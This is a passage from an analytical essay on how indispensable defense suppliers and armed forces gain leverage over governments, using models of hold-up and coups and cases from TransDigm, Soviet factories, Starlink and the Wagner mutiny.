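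The $1 trillion differs from both the switching cost and the replacement loss. Almost $400 billion of it is for one-off purchases, which belong in K. The remaining $600 billion or so covers support and related costs over an assumed equipment life of 25 years, an average of about $24 billion a year, and is closer to a provider's normal pay. The estimate also excludes the harm Europe might suffer during what the IISS calls a "window of vulnerability," although lost protection makes up most of L in the worked example.

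The time available may be short. In September 2025, an RFE/RL report on a later IISS study cited European assessments that Russia could directly threaten NATO's European members within two to five years. By American standards, producing an experienced fighter pilot can take longer than that, so new jets would at first need pilots who already fly other aircraft.

European governments can raise their budgets faster than their industries can deliver. *Europe faces large 'shortfalls' in its defence* (Heuclin, 2026) reported that military spending was growing at record levels but wide gaps remained. The European Court of Auditors (2026) points to long manufacturing lead times and a strong dependence on suppliers outside Europe. The IISS study notes that buying abroad may be quicker. But if the seller is American, Europe would replace some of its dependence on American troops with dependence on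 American parts, software and data.

Coordination may be harder to replace than equipment. IISS's *A European Way of War Without the United States* (2026) finds that NATO's European members match or exceed Russia in several categories of equipment. However, the United States provides a disproportionate share of the functions that turn separate units into a coordinated force. Europe's stopgap share, s, therefore looks high if one counts tanks and aircraft but could be much lower in a war fought without American coordination.

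### How a provider becomes irreplaceable

Williamson's account of contract renewal implies that a provider with many possible replacements at the start can become indispensable just by doing the job. Its costs fall as it gains experience, while losing bidders move their staff to other projects and the government's own specialists leave or get out of practice.

The provider in the worked example might have reached its position this way. Suppose that replacing it at the start would have cost $10 million and taken 4 months, with other means covering 60 percent of the gap. Over five years of sole supply, all three figures worsen steadily until they reach the values used earlier:

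| Years of sole supply | K ($ million) | T (months) | s | L ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.60 | 26 |
| 1 | 14 | 8 | 0.52 | 52 |
| 3 | 22 | 16 | 0.36 | 124 |
| 5 | 30 | 24 | 0.20 | 222 |

The switching cost triples, but L rises more than eightfold. Each year adds more to L than the one before, about 26 in the first year and 52 in the fifth, because the effects of a longer wait and a weaker stopgap multiply. A government that tracks only the cost of changing contracts would miss most of the increase.

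Decisions that lead to shortages can look sensible at the time. After the Cold War, the US Air Force cut its output of new active-duty pilots from 1,500 a year in 1989–90 to 500 a year in 1994–96, which let it keep more of its experienced pilots as the force shrank. Lara reports that analysts often regard the resulting imbalance as the root of today's pilot shortage. The cuts took about five years, and the service has not made up for them in the quarter century since. The F-35 program similarly prioritized buying aircraft over building repair capacity in its early years.

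Some of a government's alternatives also expire. A standard clause in American defense contracts lets the Pentagon order technical data produced under the contract, but only until three years after it accepts the last item. Officials told GAO that few remedies remain once production has ended. The F/A-18 program negotiated for a full set of technical data while it still had its final aircraft order to place.

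## What sole suppliers have extracted, and what has restrained them

### Price: TransDigm's spare parts

TransDigm Group, an American aerospace company, buys firms that are the only makers of particular aircraft parts. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc* (2021), TransDigm considers up to 400 companies a year and drops up to 370 of them because their parts are not specialized enough. Makers of specialized parts compete at low profits to supply an aircraft while it is under development. The winner often becomes the only source of spare parts for as long as the aircraft flies, typically another 25 to 30 years.

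The Defense Department's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General, had already examined TransDigm's prices in *Review of Parts Purchased From TransDigm Group, Inc* (2019). Both audits treat any profit above 15 percent of cost as excess.

| | 2019 audit | 2021 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the contracts | January 2015 to January 2017 | January 2017 to June 2019 |
| Sample | 47 parts, 113 contracts | 107 parts, 153 contracts |
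| Value of the sample | $29.7 million | $38.3 million |
| Parts made only by TransDigm | 39 | 94 |
| Parts with excess profit | 46 | 105 |
| Excess profit | $16.1 million | at least $20.8 million |
| Requests for cost data that TransDigm refused | 15 of 16 | 25 of 27 |

By this measure, excess profit made up about 54 percent of the value of each sample. One part for the F-15 fighter cost $189 to make and sold for more than $7,000, according to the chairwoman's opening statement in the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Price Gouging in Military Contracts* (2022).

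TransDigm could get its price without threatening to stop deliveries, because a contracting officer who could not negotiate a lower one had to accept it or risk leaving aircraft idle. The company's officials told the auditors that it sets prices by what customers are willing to pay. In the 2019 audit, at least five contracting officers said they needed the part so urgently that they had to pay what TransDigm asked.

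The strongest evidence of hold-up is that prices rose when TransDigm bought a supplier. The auditors could compare prices shortly before and after the purchase for 46 parts, and 44 of those prices rose immediately. The price of one battery charger had risen by an average of 2.3 percent a year for six and a half years, then jumped 60.4 percent in the year around the takeover. The Pentagon depended on the charger's maker equally before and after the sale, so the previous owners had apparently not used all their leverage. They may still have profited from it through the sale price. By 2020 TransDigm's accounts showed $7.9 billion of goodwill, the amount it had paid for companies beyond the recorded value of their assets.

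The high prices have other possible explanations. The auditors did not adjust their before-and-after comparison for changes in material costs. Representative James Comer told the House committee that the 15 percent ceiling was arbitrary, that TransDigm had followed the law, and that the Pentagon raises its own costs by placing many small orders. But the Pentagon also placed small orders with the previous owners, so order size does not readily explain the sudden increases. TransDigm objected that the auditors had counted real business costs as profit and had misleadingly expressed profit as a percentage of cost instead of revenue. Counting the omitted costs could reduce the total profit. A profit of 3,850 percent of cost is about 97 percent of revenue, but the dollar amount is the same either way.

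TransDigm agreed to repay the $16.1 million about a week after its executives testified to Congress in May 2019, according to Federal News Network's *TransDigm agrees to reimburse Pentagon following allegations of price gouging*. In January 2022 the Pentagon's purchasing agency sent 31 letters requesting refunds of the later sum. BNN Bloomberg later reported that no refunds had arrived and that the Pentagon could not compel the company to pay. The committee's chairwoman said TransDigm had not changed its behavior after the first refund. The 2021 audit does not show whether she was right, because nearly all the contracts it covers predate that refund.

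### Quality: Soviet arms factories

A Soviet arms factory could not profit in the same way, because the state based its prices on its costs, but it could gain by putting less care and cheaper materials into each weapon. *Contracting for Quality under a Dictator* (Harrison and Markevich, 2008) uses Soviet archives from 1930 to 1950 to explain how factories did this even though Stalin could have their managers shot.

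The factories had more bargaining power than the defense ministry because the ministry had to search for a maker of each new weapon, while the factories could survive without military orders. In 1938 the only maker of one type of artillery lubricator refused an order, saying its workshop was under reconstruction, and began selling the unique equipment needed to make the lubricator. When the ministry appealed to the government to force factories to accept orders, the government typically did nothing.

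By 1940 the ministry had more than 20,000 inspectors in the factories, who could reject deliveries and halt production. In two months of early 1934, the Tula gun factory presented 3,000 carbines for inspection a total of 23,000 times, almost eight times each. It also made 106 machine guns, and the inspectors accepted none. In 1940 an inspector found up to 80 defects in aircraft that their factory's quality department had approved. Harrison and Markevich found very few allegations of bribery among the inspectors.

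Yet the same inspectors often helped factories to hide late deliveries. Numbers make the reason easier to see. Suppose the ministry orders 800 tanks and pays what good ones cost. A shoddy tank costs the factory 80 percent as much as a good one but is worth only 60 percent as much to the army. If the ministry walked away, it could spend the money on 1,000 shoddy tanks from another factory, worth as much to it as 600 good ones. The original factory can therefore reduce the value of the order to about 600 before the ministry leaves. Delivering 300 good tanks and 500 shoddy ones does exactly that:

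300 + 0.6 × 500 = 600.

The army loses the equivalent of 200 good tanks, but the factory saves the cost of only 100. Both would be better off if the factory delivered 650 good tanks and no shoddy ones. The army would gain the equivalent of 50 good tanks, and the factory would save the cost of 150 tanks instead of 100. But 150 tanks would be missing, and Stalin could count tanks more easily than judge their quality, so the two sides had to conceal the shortfall.

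The archives record many such concealments. Factories reported goods as finished that they did not complete until 5 to 20 days into the following month. In 1944 an inspector and a factory director jointly reported that the factory had fulfilled 101.5 percent of its April plan, although both knew some of the weapons had arrived in May. Senior officials on both sides had approved the report. Military inspectors had reported only two of the cases that party investigators uncovered.

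Soviet defense factories obtained leniency about deadlines and, where inspection failed, about quality. Defense orders had first claim on supplies, yet Harrison and Markevich (2007), in *Quantity Versus Quality in the Soviet Market for Weapons*, note that defense plans failed more often and by wider margins than civilian ones. Shortages and bad planning are therefore less likely to explain all the late deliveries, though rapidly changing designs could account for some of the gap. The documents show that inspectors tolerated lateness, but the idea that they did so in exchange for better quality is partly an inference. Harrison and Markevich also point out that equipment such as the T-34 tank was good enough to beat the enemy, even if the army did not get everything it had paid for.

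### Policy: American support for Ukraine

On March 3, 2025, President Donald Trump suspended military aid to Ukraine, three days after quarreling publicly with President Volodymyr Zelensky at the White House. On March 5 the CIA director announced that the United States had also stopped sharing intelligence, and Washington told allies such as Britain to limit what they passed on, according to American University (2025). Defense One (2025) reported that officials confirmed the aim was to press Ukraine to negotiate with Russia.

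Zelensky had already expressed regret for the quarrel and committed himself to peace talks in a statement on March 4. Axios' *White House says Ukraine weapons and intel pause will lift* (2025) cites a source close to his government who attributed the statement to the loss of intelligence. If the source is right, the cutoff began before the public announcement. The source said that Ukraine could have managed for quite some time without American weapons, but that losing the intelligence harmed its operations immediately. Ukraine thus had a stopgap for the weapons but very little to replace the intelligence.

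On March 11 Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, on condition that Russia did the same. The United States agreed to lift the intelligence pause immediately and resume military aid, according to The Star's *Text of US-Ukraine statement paving way for resumption of aid, intelligence sharing* (2025). Zelensky said Ukraine had proposed a truce only in the air and at sea, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. will resume Ukraine military aid and intelligence* (2025). Ukraine's main concession was therefore to accept a complete ceasefire instead of a partial one.

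The ceasefire offer committed Ukraine to little unless Russia also accepted, and it put pressure on Moscow. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said a Russian refusal would show who was preventing peace. Ukraine might therefore have agreed even without the suspension. The Americans said publicly what they were trying to do, but it is harder to establish how much their pressure on Ukraine changed the result.

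The pause may also have helped Russia retake territory in its Kursk region, where Ukrainian troops had been losing ground for months. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, was "pretty confident" that the cutoff hastened Ukraine's withdrawal, but he cautioned in the Washington Examiner's *Did the US intel and military support pause lead to Russia's Kursk* that correlation is not causation. The expert writing for American University adds that commanders who cannot predict their supplies take fewer risks and favor defense over attack.

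Ukraine was in the bargaining position the theory describes, because it had planned its operations around a provider it could not soon replace. One could object to calling this a hold-up, since the United States was giving most of the support and had a right to attach conditions. That is a reasonable point about U.S. obligations, but not about Ukraine's bargaining position.

### Starlink and Dragon

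Ukraine's forces also rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In October 2022 CNN reported that SpaceX had asked the Pentagon in September to take over paying for the service in Ukraine, saying it could not keep paying indefinitely. SpaceX estimated the cost at nearly $400 million for the 12 months after the request. Musk soon announced that SpaceX would continue anyway, but in June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine. The purchase may have been a concession to a provider that Ukraine could not do without, or it may equally have been ordinary payment for a service that SpaceX had partly donated at first, when few people expected so long a war.

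SpaceX also decided where the service would work. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to provide coverage near Crimea for a sea-drone attack on Russia's fleet. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch the coverage off, but later corrected this to say that it had not been on. Musk said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation of the war. In February 2023 the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said it had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones. These episodes show that residual control rights can give a provider a veto over some of its customer's operations. They were not bargaining in the usual sense, because SpaceX was not asking for anything in return.

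Another government can also use a supplier's service as leverage. In February 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink if Ukraine did not sign an agreement on its minerals. Musk called the report false. Ukraine signed an agreement that April, but it had many other reasons to, including its need for American weapons and intelligence.

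During a public quarrel with Musk in June 2025, Trump suggested canceling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would start retiring its Dragon spacecraft at once. Dragon was then the only American vehicle regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, because Boeing's Starliner had suffered serious faults on its crewed test flight. Musk withdrew the threat within hours. SpaceX kept its contracts but gained no new terms.

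The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that a government review had found most of SpaceX's contracts too important to cancel. That suggests the government's dependence on SpaceX protected the company, with or without the threat to decommission Dragon. But the two men's anger also faded, and canceling the contracts would have been legally difficult. Dragon is mainly a civilian spacecraft, so the case is an imperfect guide to defense suppliers.

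### Why providers often hold back

TransDigm and the Soviet factories routinely used their position, while Musk abandoned his threat on the day he made it. Benjamin Klein, who helped devise the printing press example, offers a way to explain such differences in *Why Hold-Ups Occur* (1996). A company that holds up its partner gains now but may lose the future profits from the relationship. Other customers may also hear of it and avoid the company or demand better terms. Klein uses the term "self-enforcing range" for the conditions in which these losses exceed the gain. Within that range, each side behaves well without a court forcing it to, and hold-ups occur when events push the relationship outside it.

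In the worked example, an equal split gave the provider a concession of $90 million in peacetime and $186 million at the start of a six-month war. Suppose that holding up the government would cost the provider $150 million in future profits, because the government would replace it as soon as possible and its reputation would suffer. The provider then has no reason to make a demand in peacetime, but it has one when war breaks out. A long record of good behavior in peacetime is therefore weak evidence of how a provider will act when the stakes rise.

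A fixed price in a written contract stops a supplier from demanding more after a small change in costs. But if conditions change a great deal, one side can seriously harm the other by insisting on the letter of the contract. Klein argues that this is one reason companies leave some terms open and rely partly on trust.

TransDigm seems to have had little to fear from losing Pentagon orders most of the time. The Pentagon could not easily buy elsewhere, and most of TransDigm's units could have survived without selling to it directly. Those direct sales made up about 10 percent or less of the total at 13 of the 19 units in the 2021 audit. The group as a whole had more to lose. Federal News Network reported that defense made up 35 percent of its $3.8 billion in sales in 2018. Soviet factories risked even less than TransDigm, since they often had not wanted the military orders in the first place.

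SpaceX, by contrast, had billions of dollars of government work at risk. It never carried out its threat, but the threat still hurt the company, because reminding a customer of its dependence gives the customer a reason to find a second source. The Washington Post reported that NASA and Pentagon officials urged SpaceX's competitors to speed up work on alternative rockets and spacecraft.

A state that supplies another's defense can damage its reputation in the same way. In March 2025 Portugal's defense minister cited the unpredictability of American policy as a reason to hesitate over buying the F-35. But lost arms sales come later and mostly hurt manufacturers, so a president who wants a quick diplomatic result may give them little weight. A supplier that no longer values the relationship has even less reason for restraint.

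### Large customers and the defense mergers

A government is often the only large buyer of a weapon, which gives it some bargaining power. Rodrigo Carril and Mark Duggan study how much this helps in *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement* (2020). Large-scale mergers among American defense contractors in the 1990s removed competitors in some product markets and left others almost unchanged, so Carril and Duggan could compare the two.

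Where mergers increased concentration, the Pentagon awarded more of its spending without competition or after receiving only one bid. It also relied more on contracts that reimburse a supplier's costs and less on fixed-price contracts. But Carril and Duggan found no evidence of a significant rise in the cost of large weapon systems or in total spending in the affected markets. They infer that the government's power as a buyer stopped the merged companies from charging more.

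That explanation is plausible, because a company that builds fighters for one government cannot easily sell them elsewhere. But the evidence for this bargaining power is indirect. Savings from the mergers could have offset higher profit margins, and contractors could have benefited by lowering quality or delivering late, which would not show up in prices. The results also conflict less with the TransDigm audits than they first appear to. Senior officials watch the price of a major weapon closely, whereas 80 percent of the parts that TransDigm sells to the Pentagon are on contracts worth less than $50,000. The Pentagon can therefore bargain effectively over major weapons and still overpay on thousands of smaller contracts.

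### Audits and laws that compel supply

Audits make it harder for a supplier to hide a concession in its prices. In the 2019 audit, the auditors considered the profit reasonable on only one contract, at 11 percent. That was also the only contract for which the contracting officer had used cost data. American law required TransDigm to provide certified data for it because of its size. One contract is weak evidence, but the wider pattern also suggests that cost data limits profits. More than 95 percent of TransDigm's contracts in the 2021 audit period were too small for this rule to apply, and in 2018 Congress raised the threshold from $750,000 to $2 million.

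Defense officials proposed requiring suppliers to provide cost data when other pricing information was inadequate, but Congress left the proposal out of its defense act for fiscal 2021. Even with the data, an officer who must have the part has limited power to refuse the price, but can at least show superiors how much the dependence costs and which parts most need another source. The Pentagon often lacks the information to look for other sources. Its purchasing agency did not know who owned the technical data rights for 62 of the 107 parts in the 2021 audit.

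A government can also order a company to supply it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require American companies to accept defense orders and fill them before other customers' orders. The Pentagon threatened to use it against the AI company Anthropic in 2026. The act is most useful when a supplier can already make the product but would rather sell it to someone else. It gives less protection against high prices, because the rules for these orders let a supplier refuse one if the buyer will not meet its regular prices and terms, and the regular price of a part with only one maker may already be inflated.

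Compulsion also works poorly when the government needs effort or skill that it cannot easily measure. Soviet factories delivered shoddy weapons despite penalties far harsher than any in the American act. American courts also limit coercion. In 1952, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. A government has no legal power to compel a foreign state, and it may be unable to enforce an order against a private army.

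### The dispute over Fisher Body

For decades, economists' standard example of hold-up was General Motors' relationship with Fisher Body, which supplied its car bodies. In 1919 GM bought 60 percent of Fisher's stock and agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6 percent. Klein, Crawford and Alchian argued in 1978 that demand for closed cars then grew far more than either side had expected, and that Fisher took advantage of the contract. Fisher could earn more by using labor-intensive methods, because its profit was a percentage of its costs, and it refused to put its plants next to GM's. On this account, GM bought the rest of Fisher in 1926 to end the hold-up.

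Several scholars challenged this story in 2000. Ronald Coase, whose work on why firms exist had helped to inspire the theory, found that Fisher had in fact built plants near GM's and concluded that no hold-up had taken place. He also pointed to A. O. Smith, which supplied GM with car frames from a highly specialized plant for decades and remained independent. In *The Fable of Fisher Body* (2000), Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber describe a relationship based on trust. They argue that GM bought the rest of the company to coordinate production better and to secure the services of the Fisher brothers, who ran it.

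Klein replied with a narrower claim. He accepted that the contract had worked well for several years, but argued that it broke down around 1925, when GM's demand for bodies surged and Fisher resisted investing in a new plant that GM wanted in Flint, Michigan. In his terms, the relationship had left its self-enforcing range. Coase rejected this version too. Klein's account is coherent, but the evidence for it is thin, and better coordination explains GM's purchase of Fisher at least as well.

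The theory does not depend on the Fisher Body case, because the tests that Williamson counted cover many industries. The dispute mainly shows how easily one can assume that hold-up connects a dependent customer to a costly outcome. The evidence on TransDigm is stronger than the evidence on Fisher Body, because auditors obtained the company's costs and could compare prices before and after its takeovers. The evidence from the Starlink episodes is weaker, because accounts conflict on what SpaceX did and why.

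Robert Freeland's *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* (2000) may be the most relevant paper in this debate for armed forces. He argues that GM became more vulnerable to the Fisher brothers after it bought into their company, because it then relied on their personal skills and they could threaten to leave. If he is right, taking over a defense contractor may only shift the leverage from its owners to its skilled staff.

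## Why the problem is harder when the provider is armed

The usual remedy for hold-up is to buy the supplier. Most governments have already done the equivalent with their armies, since they own the bases and weapons and employ the soldiers. But this may not be enough. In Hart's example, a power plant buys the coal mine that supplies it, but if the mine's manager is indispensable, she can still demand a huge raise for digging cleaner coal.

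Buying a force's bases and equipment reduces its leverage much more when replacement is slow because of equipment than when it is slow because of training. In the worked example, dismissing the force would cost the government $222 million. Suppose the government bought the force's bases and equipment, cutting the switching cost from $30 million to $10 million. If equipment was the bottleneck, the replacement time might also fall from 24 months to 9, and L would drop to 10 + 0.8 × 10 × 9 = $82 million. If the delay comes from training people, the replacement time stays at 24 months and L drops only to 10 + 0.8 × 10 × 24 = $202 million, a reduction of less than a tenth.

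### Employees who cannot be replaced

In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Hart, Shleifer and Vishny model a government's choice between employing people and contracting out. A manager runs a facility, such as a prison, under an agreement that fixes the basic service but leaves room for changes. The manager can look for ways to cut costs, which usually lowers quality, or ways to raise quality. A contractor who owns the facility can cut costs without permission, while a government employee needs permission for any change. The government can also carry out the employee's idea with a different manager.

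Suppose an employee finds an improvement worth 100. If the government could replace the employee and still get 80 of that, they bargain only over the other 20, and an equal split gives the employee 10. If the improvement is worthless without the employee, they bargain over the full 100 and the employee gets 50. A private contractor would also get 50 for a quality improvement worth 100.

This model's conclusion that having an employee who is hard to replace can be an advantage does not carry over well to armies. In the model, such an employee tries harder because someone who expects 50 for a good idea puts in more effort than someone who expects 10. But the model assumes that the employee delivers the basic service and that the two sides bargain only over improvements. An army can withhold the basic service, which puts the government's whole replacement loss at stake.

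Hart and colleagues treat employees as easier to replace than contractors, because a contractor who owns the facility can stop the government from using an idea with a different manager. They assume how much of an idea's value the government can keep after replacing an employee. Treating employees as easier to replace is reasonable for a prison warden, but less so for a squadron of pilots who each took five years to train. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* drops this assumption and attributes employees' weak incentives to their lack of control rights, which it traces to the government's looser budgets.

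Hart and colleagues make a strong case for keeping the police and armed forces public. They imagine a country that sells its nuclear weapons to a company under a contract governing their use if an attack threatens. In an emergency, the company could find a gap in the contract and withhold the weapons until it received a huge payment, or even threaten to use them against the country itself. They are less concerned about private weapons makers, because a buyer can specify how a weapon must perform.

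They accept that a general on the state's payroll could attempt the same thing. But they see an advantage in public control because the government can fire a general as soon as it suspects treason, whereas it would have to wait for a private company to break its contract, by which time it might be too late.

This advantage depends on whether other soldiers accept the dismissal. In April 1951 President Truman relieved General Douglas MacArthur of command during the Korean War, and the army carried on under a new commander. In October 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and named a successor. Senior officers sided with Musharraf and refused to accept the change, and within hours troops had seized the government. A government can therefore have many qualified candidates for every senior post and still depend on an army it cannot replace.

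Hart and John Moore found that assets should belong to the people who are indispensable to their use, since ownership encourages those people to invest. Taken literally, this leads to the awkward recommendation that an irreplaceable army should own its tanks. In the theory, such a transfer is fair because the new owner pays in advance for the leverage that ownership brings, much as a supplier that expects to overcharge later can start with a low bid.

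Hart and colleagues explain why this payment may be impossible, using the example of a company that takes over a country's foreign policy. The government would need to change its instructions constantly, and the company could charge for every change. To compensate the government, the company would have to pay a vast sum at the start, which it probably would not have. A bank would hesitate to lend the money, because the company could later threaten to stop extracting money from the government unless the bank reduced the debt. A private army that could hold up a whole country would face the same difficulty.

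### What weapons change

A court ruling against a disobedient army has little effect unless another armed force enforces it. For the same reason, ownership gives the state less control when the provider is armed. The state has the right to decide where its tanks go, but that right has little effect if the crews refuse to drive them there.

An armed provider can also take what the government refuses to give. Coups have been a common way for rulers to lose office. McMahon and Slantchev cite a count of 260 coups between 1919 and 2004, nearly 9 percent of all leadership changes. They also cite another study in which coups account for more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional leadership changes in dictatorships from 1945 to 2002.

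The possibility of a coup increases what the government must concede to the force, even if the force never attempts one. In the worked example, an equal split gave the force a concession of $90 million. Suppose the force has a 40 percent chance of seizing power, success would be worth $500 million to it, and failure would cost it $100 million. An attempt is then worth 0.4 × 500 − 0.6 × 100 = $140 million on average. The force would rather attempt a coup than accept $90 million, so the government has to offer at least $140 million.

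Weapons also raise the limit on what a government would concede to avoid dismissing a force. Dismissal costs $222 million if the force leaves peacefully. If there is a 10 percent chance that it instead attacks the government and does $1 billion of damage, the expected cost is 222 + 0.1 × 1,000 = $322 million. A government might therefore have reason to make a concession that it would refuse to an unarmed supplier with the same skills and replacement time.

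### Why a promise to keep paying may fail

A government could try to buy an army's loyalty by promising years of good pay, but the army has to believe that the payments will continue when the government no longer needs it. Acemoglu and colleagues model this problem with a rich elite that builds an army to repress the citizens. If repression fails, a democracy inherits the army. It has no use for so many soldiers and will disband the army as soon as it can, one period later.

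During that one period, the soldiers can accept the government's pay and return to civilian life, or they can attempt a coup. If the coup succeeds, they rule permanently and pay themselves as much as taxes can raise. To prevent a coup, the government therefore has to pay them enough in a single period to make up for everything they could expect from military rule.

Suppose a soldier would earn 1 per period as a civilian and 3 under military rule, and values a payment in the next period at 90 percent of the same payment now. An income of 1 per period forever, starting next period, is then worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 today. If a coup has a 10 percent chance of success, the pay that prevents it is

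9 × 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 1.8.

If a coup has a 20 percent chance of success, the government must pay each soldier 3.6 to prevent it, but taxes can raise at most 3 per soldier. With these numbers, the government can buy off only coups whose chance of success is below about 17 percent.

A regime that expects to need the army for longer can pay it much less in each period. In the same model, an elite that still uses the soldiers for repression can prevent a coup that has a 20 percent chance of success by paying them about 1.26 per period, because they expect the pay to continue. The democracy fails to prevent the coup even though it would be willing to spend more. Both the soldiers and the citizens would be better off if the democracy could commit to future payments.

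Anything that increases what soldiers would gain by taking power makes the problem worse. Acemoglu and colleagues find that coups against a new democracy are more likely when the country has large natural resources, since the soldiers could take the income from them. Greater inequality also makes coups more likely, partly because it makes life as a poor civilian less attractive to soldiers.

McMahon and Slantchev doubt that the promise is this weak. They argue that a government cannot disband its army overnight, so the continuing danger of a coup gives it a reason to keep paying. This objection is fair while the army remains strong. It is weaker once the government starts dismissing soldiers or building another force, because the army can see that it will soon pose less danger and the government will have less reason to pay.

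Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, model a government that keeps its army small because conflict over public spending prevents it from credibly promising military pay. McMahon and Slantchev object that the model cannot explain why coups happen, since none occurs in it.

A government may also keep its army weak during a civil war. In *Persistence of civil wars*, Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010) argue that defeating rebels requires a fairly strong army, but that in countries with weak institutions such an army may then gain excessive influence or stage a coup. A government that loses little income from the fighting may therefore prefer to let it continue.

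### Whether an enemy makes the army more dangerous

Two of the models, for different reasons, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the traditional view, which is that a serious enemy forces a ruler to build a strong army and that a strong army threatens the ruler.

In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues add a foreign enemy that would invade if the country had no army. The democracy cannot disband its soldiers until this threat ends, so they can expect to keep their jobs and pay for longer. With the same incomes as before, a lower chance that the threat ends in any period lets the government buy off more dangerous coups:

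| Chance each period that the threat ends | Highest chance of coup success that pay can offset |
|---|---|
| 100% | 17% |
| 20% | 23% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 5% | 48% |

A lasting threat thus makes the promise of future pay believable, so the model predicts fewer coups. It does not predict that the army has less leverage, because the government prevents coups by continuing to pay.

For McMahon and Slantchev, what matters is that a general who seizes power also inherits the enemy. In their model, the army's chance of beating an opponent is its share of the two sides' combined strength. Suppose the army has a strength of 4 and the ruler's own guards have a strength of 1, so a coup succeeds 80 percent of the time. Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, loyal service is worth 0.25, and attempting a coup costs 0.3 regardless of the result. The general enjoys either position only if the army then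 defeats the enemy:

| Enemy's strength | Chance of defeating it | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 | 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.34 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.10 |

The general rebels when the enemy is weak and stays loyal when it is strong, so a ruler who does not know the enemy's strength cannot tell how strong an army it is safe to keep. Reducing the army's strength from 4 to about 2.2 would keep the general loyal in both cases, but would lower the army's chance of beating the strong enemy from 50 percent to 35 percent.

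McMahon and Slantchev also argue that a ruler does better to appoint a capable general and provide fewer troops and weapons than to appoint an incompetent one, since talent, unlike equipment, is free. Their model casts doubt on the common belief that dictators deliberately appoint incompetent generals because such generals are less dangerous. The argument assumes that a ruler can adjust the general's resources precisely, and it leaves out the danger Paine emphasizes, that a capable army can let the ruler fall without serious harm to itself.

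The 2012 coup in Mali is one case that fits poorly with the idea that a grave threat keeps soldiers loyal. That March, officers overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré during a rebellion by Tuareg fighters in the north, and within weeks the rebels controlled the north's main towns. McMahon and Slantchev mention the coup to show that an enemy does not disappear when the government changes, but it also shows that the rebellion did not deter the officers. Their model could still explain the coup if the officers thought the rebels were weaker than the president did. McMahon and Slantchev acknowledge that such disagreements are hard to measure directly, which makes their explanation difficult to test. They suggest using peace, crisis and war as rough indicators, on the assumption that disagreement is greatest in a long peace.

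The source of the threat probably matters too. Milan Svolik's *Contracting on Violence* concerns dictators who face mass, organized and potentially violent opposition at home. Only the military can defeat such opposition, and it exploits this position. This is hold-up by an indispensable provider that might stage a coup if its demands are refused. McMahon and Slantchev summarize Svolik as arguing that coups occur when the military believes the ruler has broken their bargain. They reply that soldiers can easily observe the largest items in the bargain, such as the defense budget. Smaller favors and private assurances are easier to dispute.

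These models differ less on hold-up than on coups. In each, a government that needs an army either pays for its loyalty or limits its strength, and an external enemy changes which option is better for the government. None of the models implies that a government can get strong protection from a single force without giving it more than ordinary wages.

### Acting before the replacement is ready

A government can reduce its dependence on an armed provider by building a substitute, but the provider may act before the substitute is ready. Suppose the force in the example has a 40 percent chance of seizing power now, but would have only a 20 percent chance in a year, once a rival force is ready. The average value of an attempt would then fall from $140 million to 0.2 × $500 million − 0.8 × $100 million = $20 million. If the force expects no better option next year, it has a reason to try to seize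 power now.

The government could prevent this by immediately paying the force at least $120 million, the difference between the two values. A promise to pay later would be less convincing, since the rival force is meant to make such payments unnecessary. Secrecy would also help, but new barracks, recruits and weapons are hard to hide from an army.

The Wagner Group, a Russian private army led by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, went from bargaining to mutiny in less than two months. Wagner was leading Russia's assault on the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut but relied on the Defense Ministry for ammunition.

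- In February 2023 Prigozhin said that Wagner had stopped recruiting prisoners, who had supplied much of its manpower. The ministry was by then recruiting prisoners for its own units.
- On May 5 Prigozhin blamed the defense minister and the chief of the general staff for a shortage of shells and threatened to pull Wagner out of Bakhmut on May 10.
- On May 7 he said the ministry had promised as much ammunition as Wagner needed. Two days later he complained that only a tenth of it had arrived, and said that his men had been told leaving would be treason. They stayed.
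- On May 20 Prigozhin announced the capture of Bakhmut, and Wagner began handing over its positions to the regular army a few days later.
- On June 10 the ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by July 1. Prigozhin refused the next day, and President Vladimir Putin publicly supported the order on June 13.
- On June 23 Prigozhin accused the ministry of attacking Wagner's camps and began a mutiny. The next day his men occupied a military headquarters in the city of Rostov-on-Don, shot down several aircraft and advanced to within about 200 kilometers of Moscow. They turned back after a deal that dropped the charges against them and sent Prigozhin to Belarus.
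- On August 23 Prigozhin died in a plane crash. The Kremlin denied responsibility.

The threat in May was a hold-up in the ordinary sense. Wagner was doing a job that Russia could not quickly give to anyone else, and Prigozhin demanded better terms for continuing and got at least a promise of them. But the ministry had leverage too, because it controlled the supply of shells. The Russian state was also Wagner's main source of money. Putin later said it had spent about 86 billion rubles, roughly $1 billion, on Wagner's pay and bonuses in the year to May 2023.

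By June, Wagner could no longer gain much by threatening to withhold its services. It had left Bakhmut, the regular army held its positions, and the front did not collapse during the mutiny. But Wagner still had thousands of armed men. The ministry's order would have ended its independence within three weeks, and Prigozhin rebelled a week before the deadline. This timing fits the prediction that a force will act while it still can. The mutiny also shows that replacing a force's services does not remove its ability to attack.

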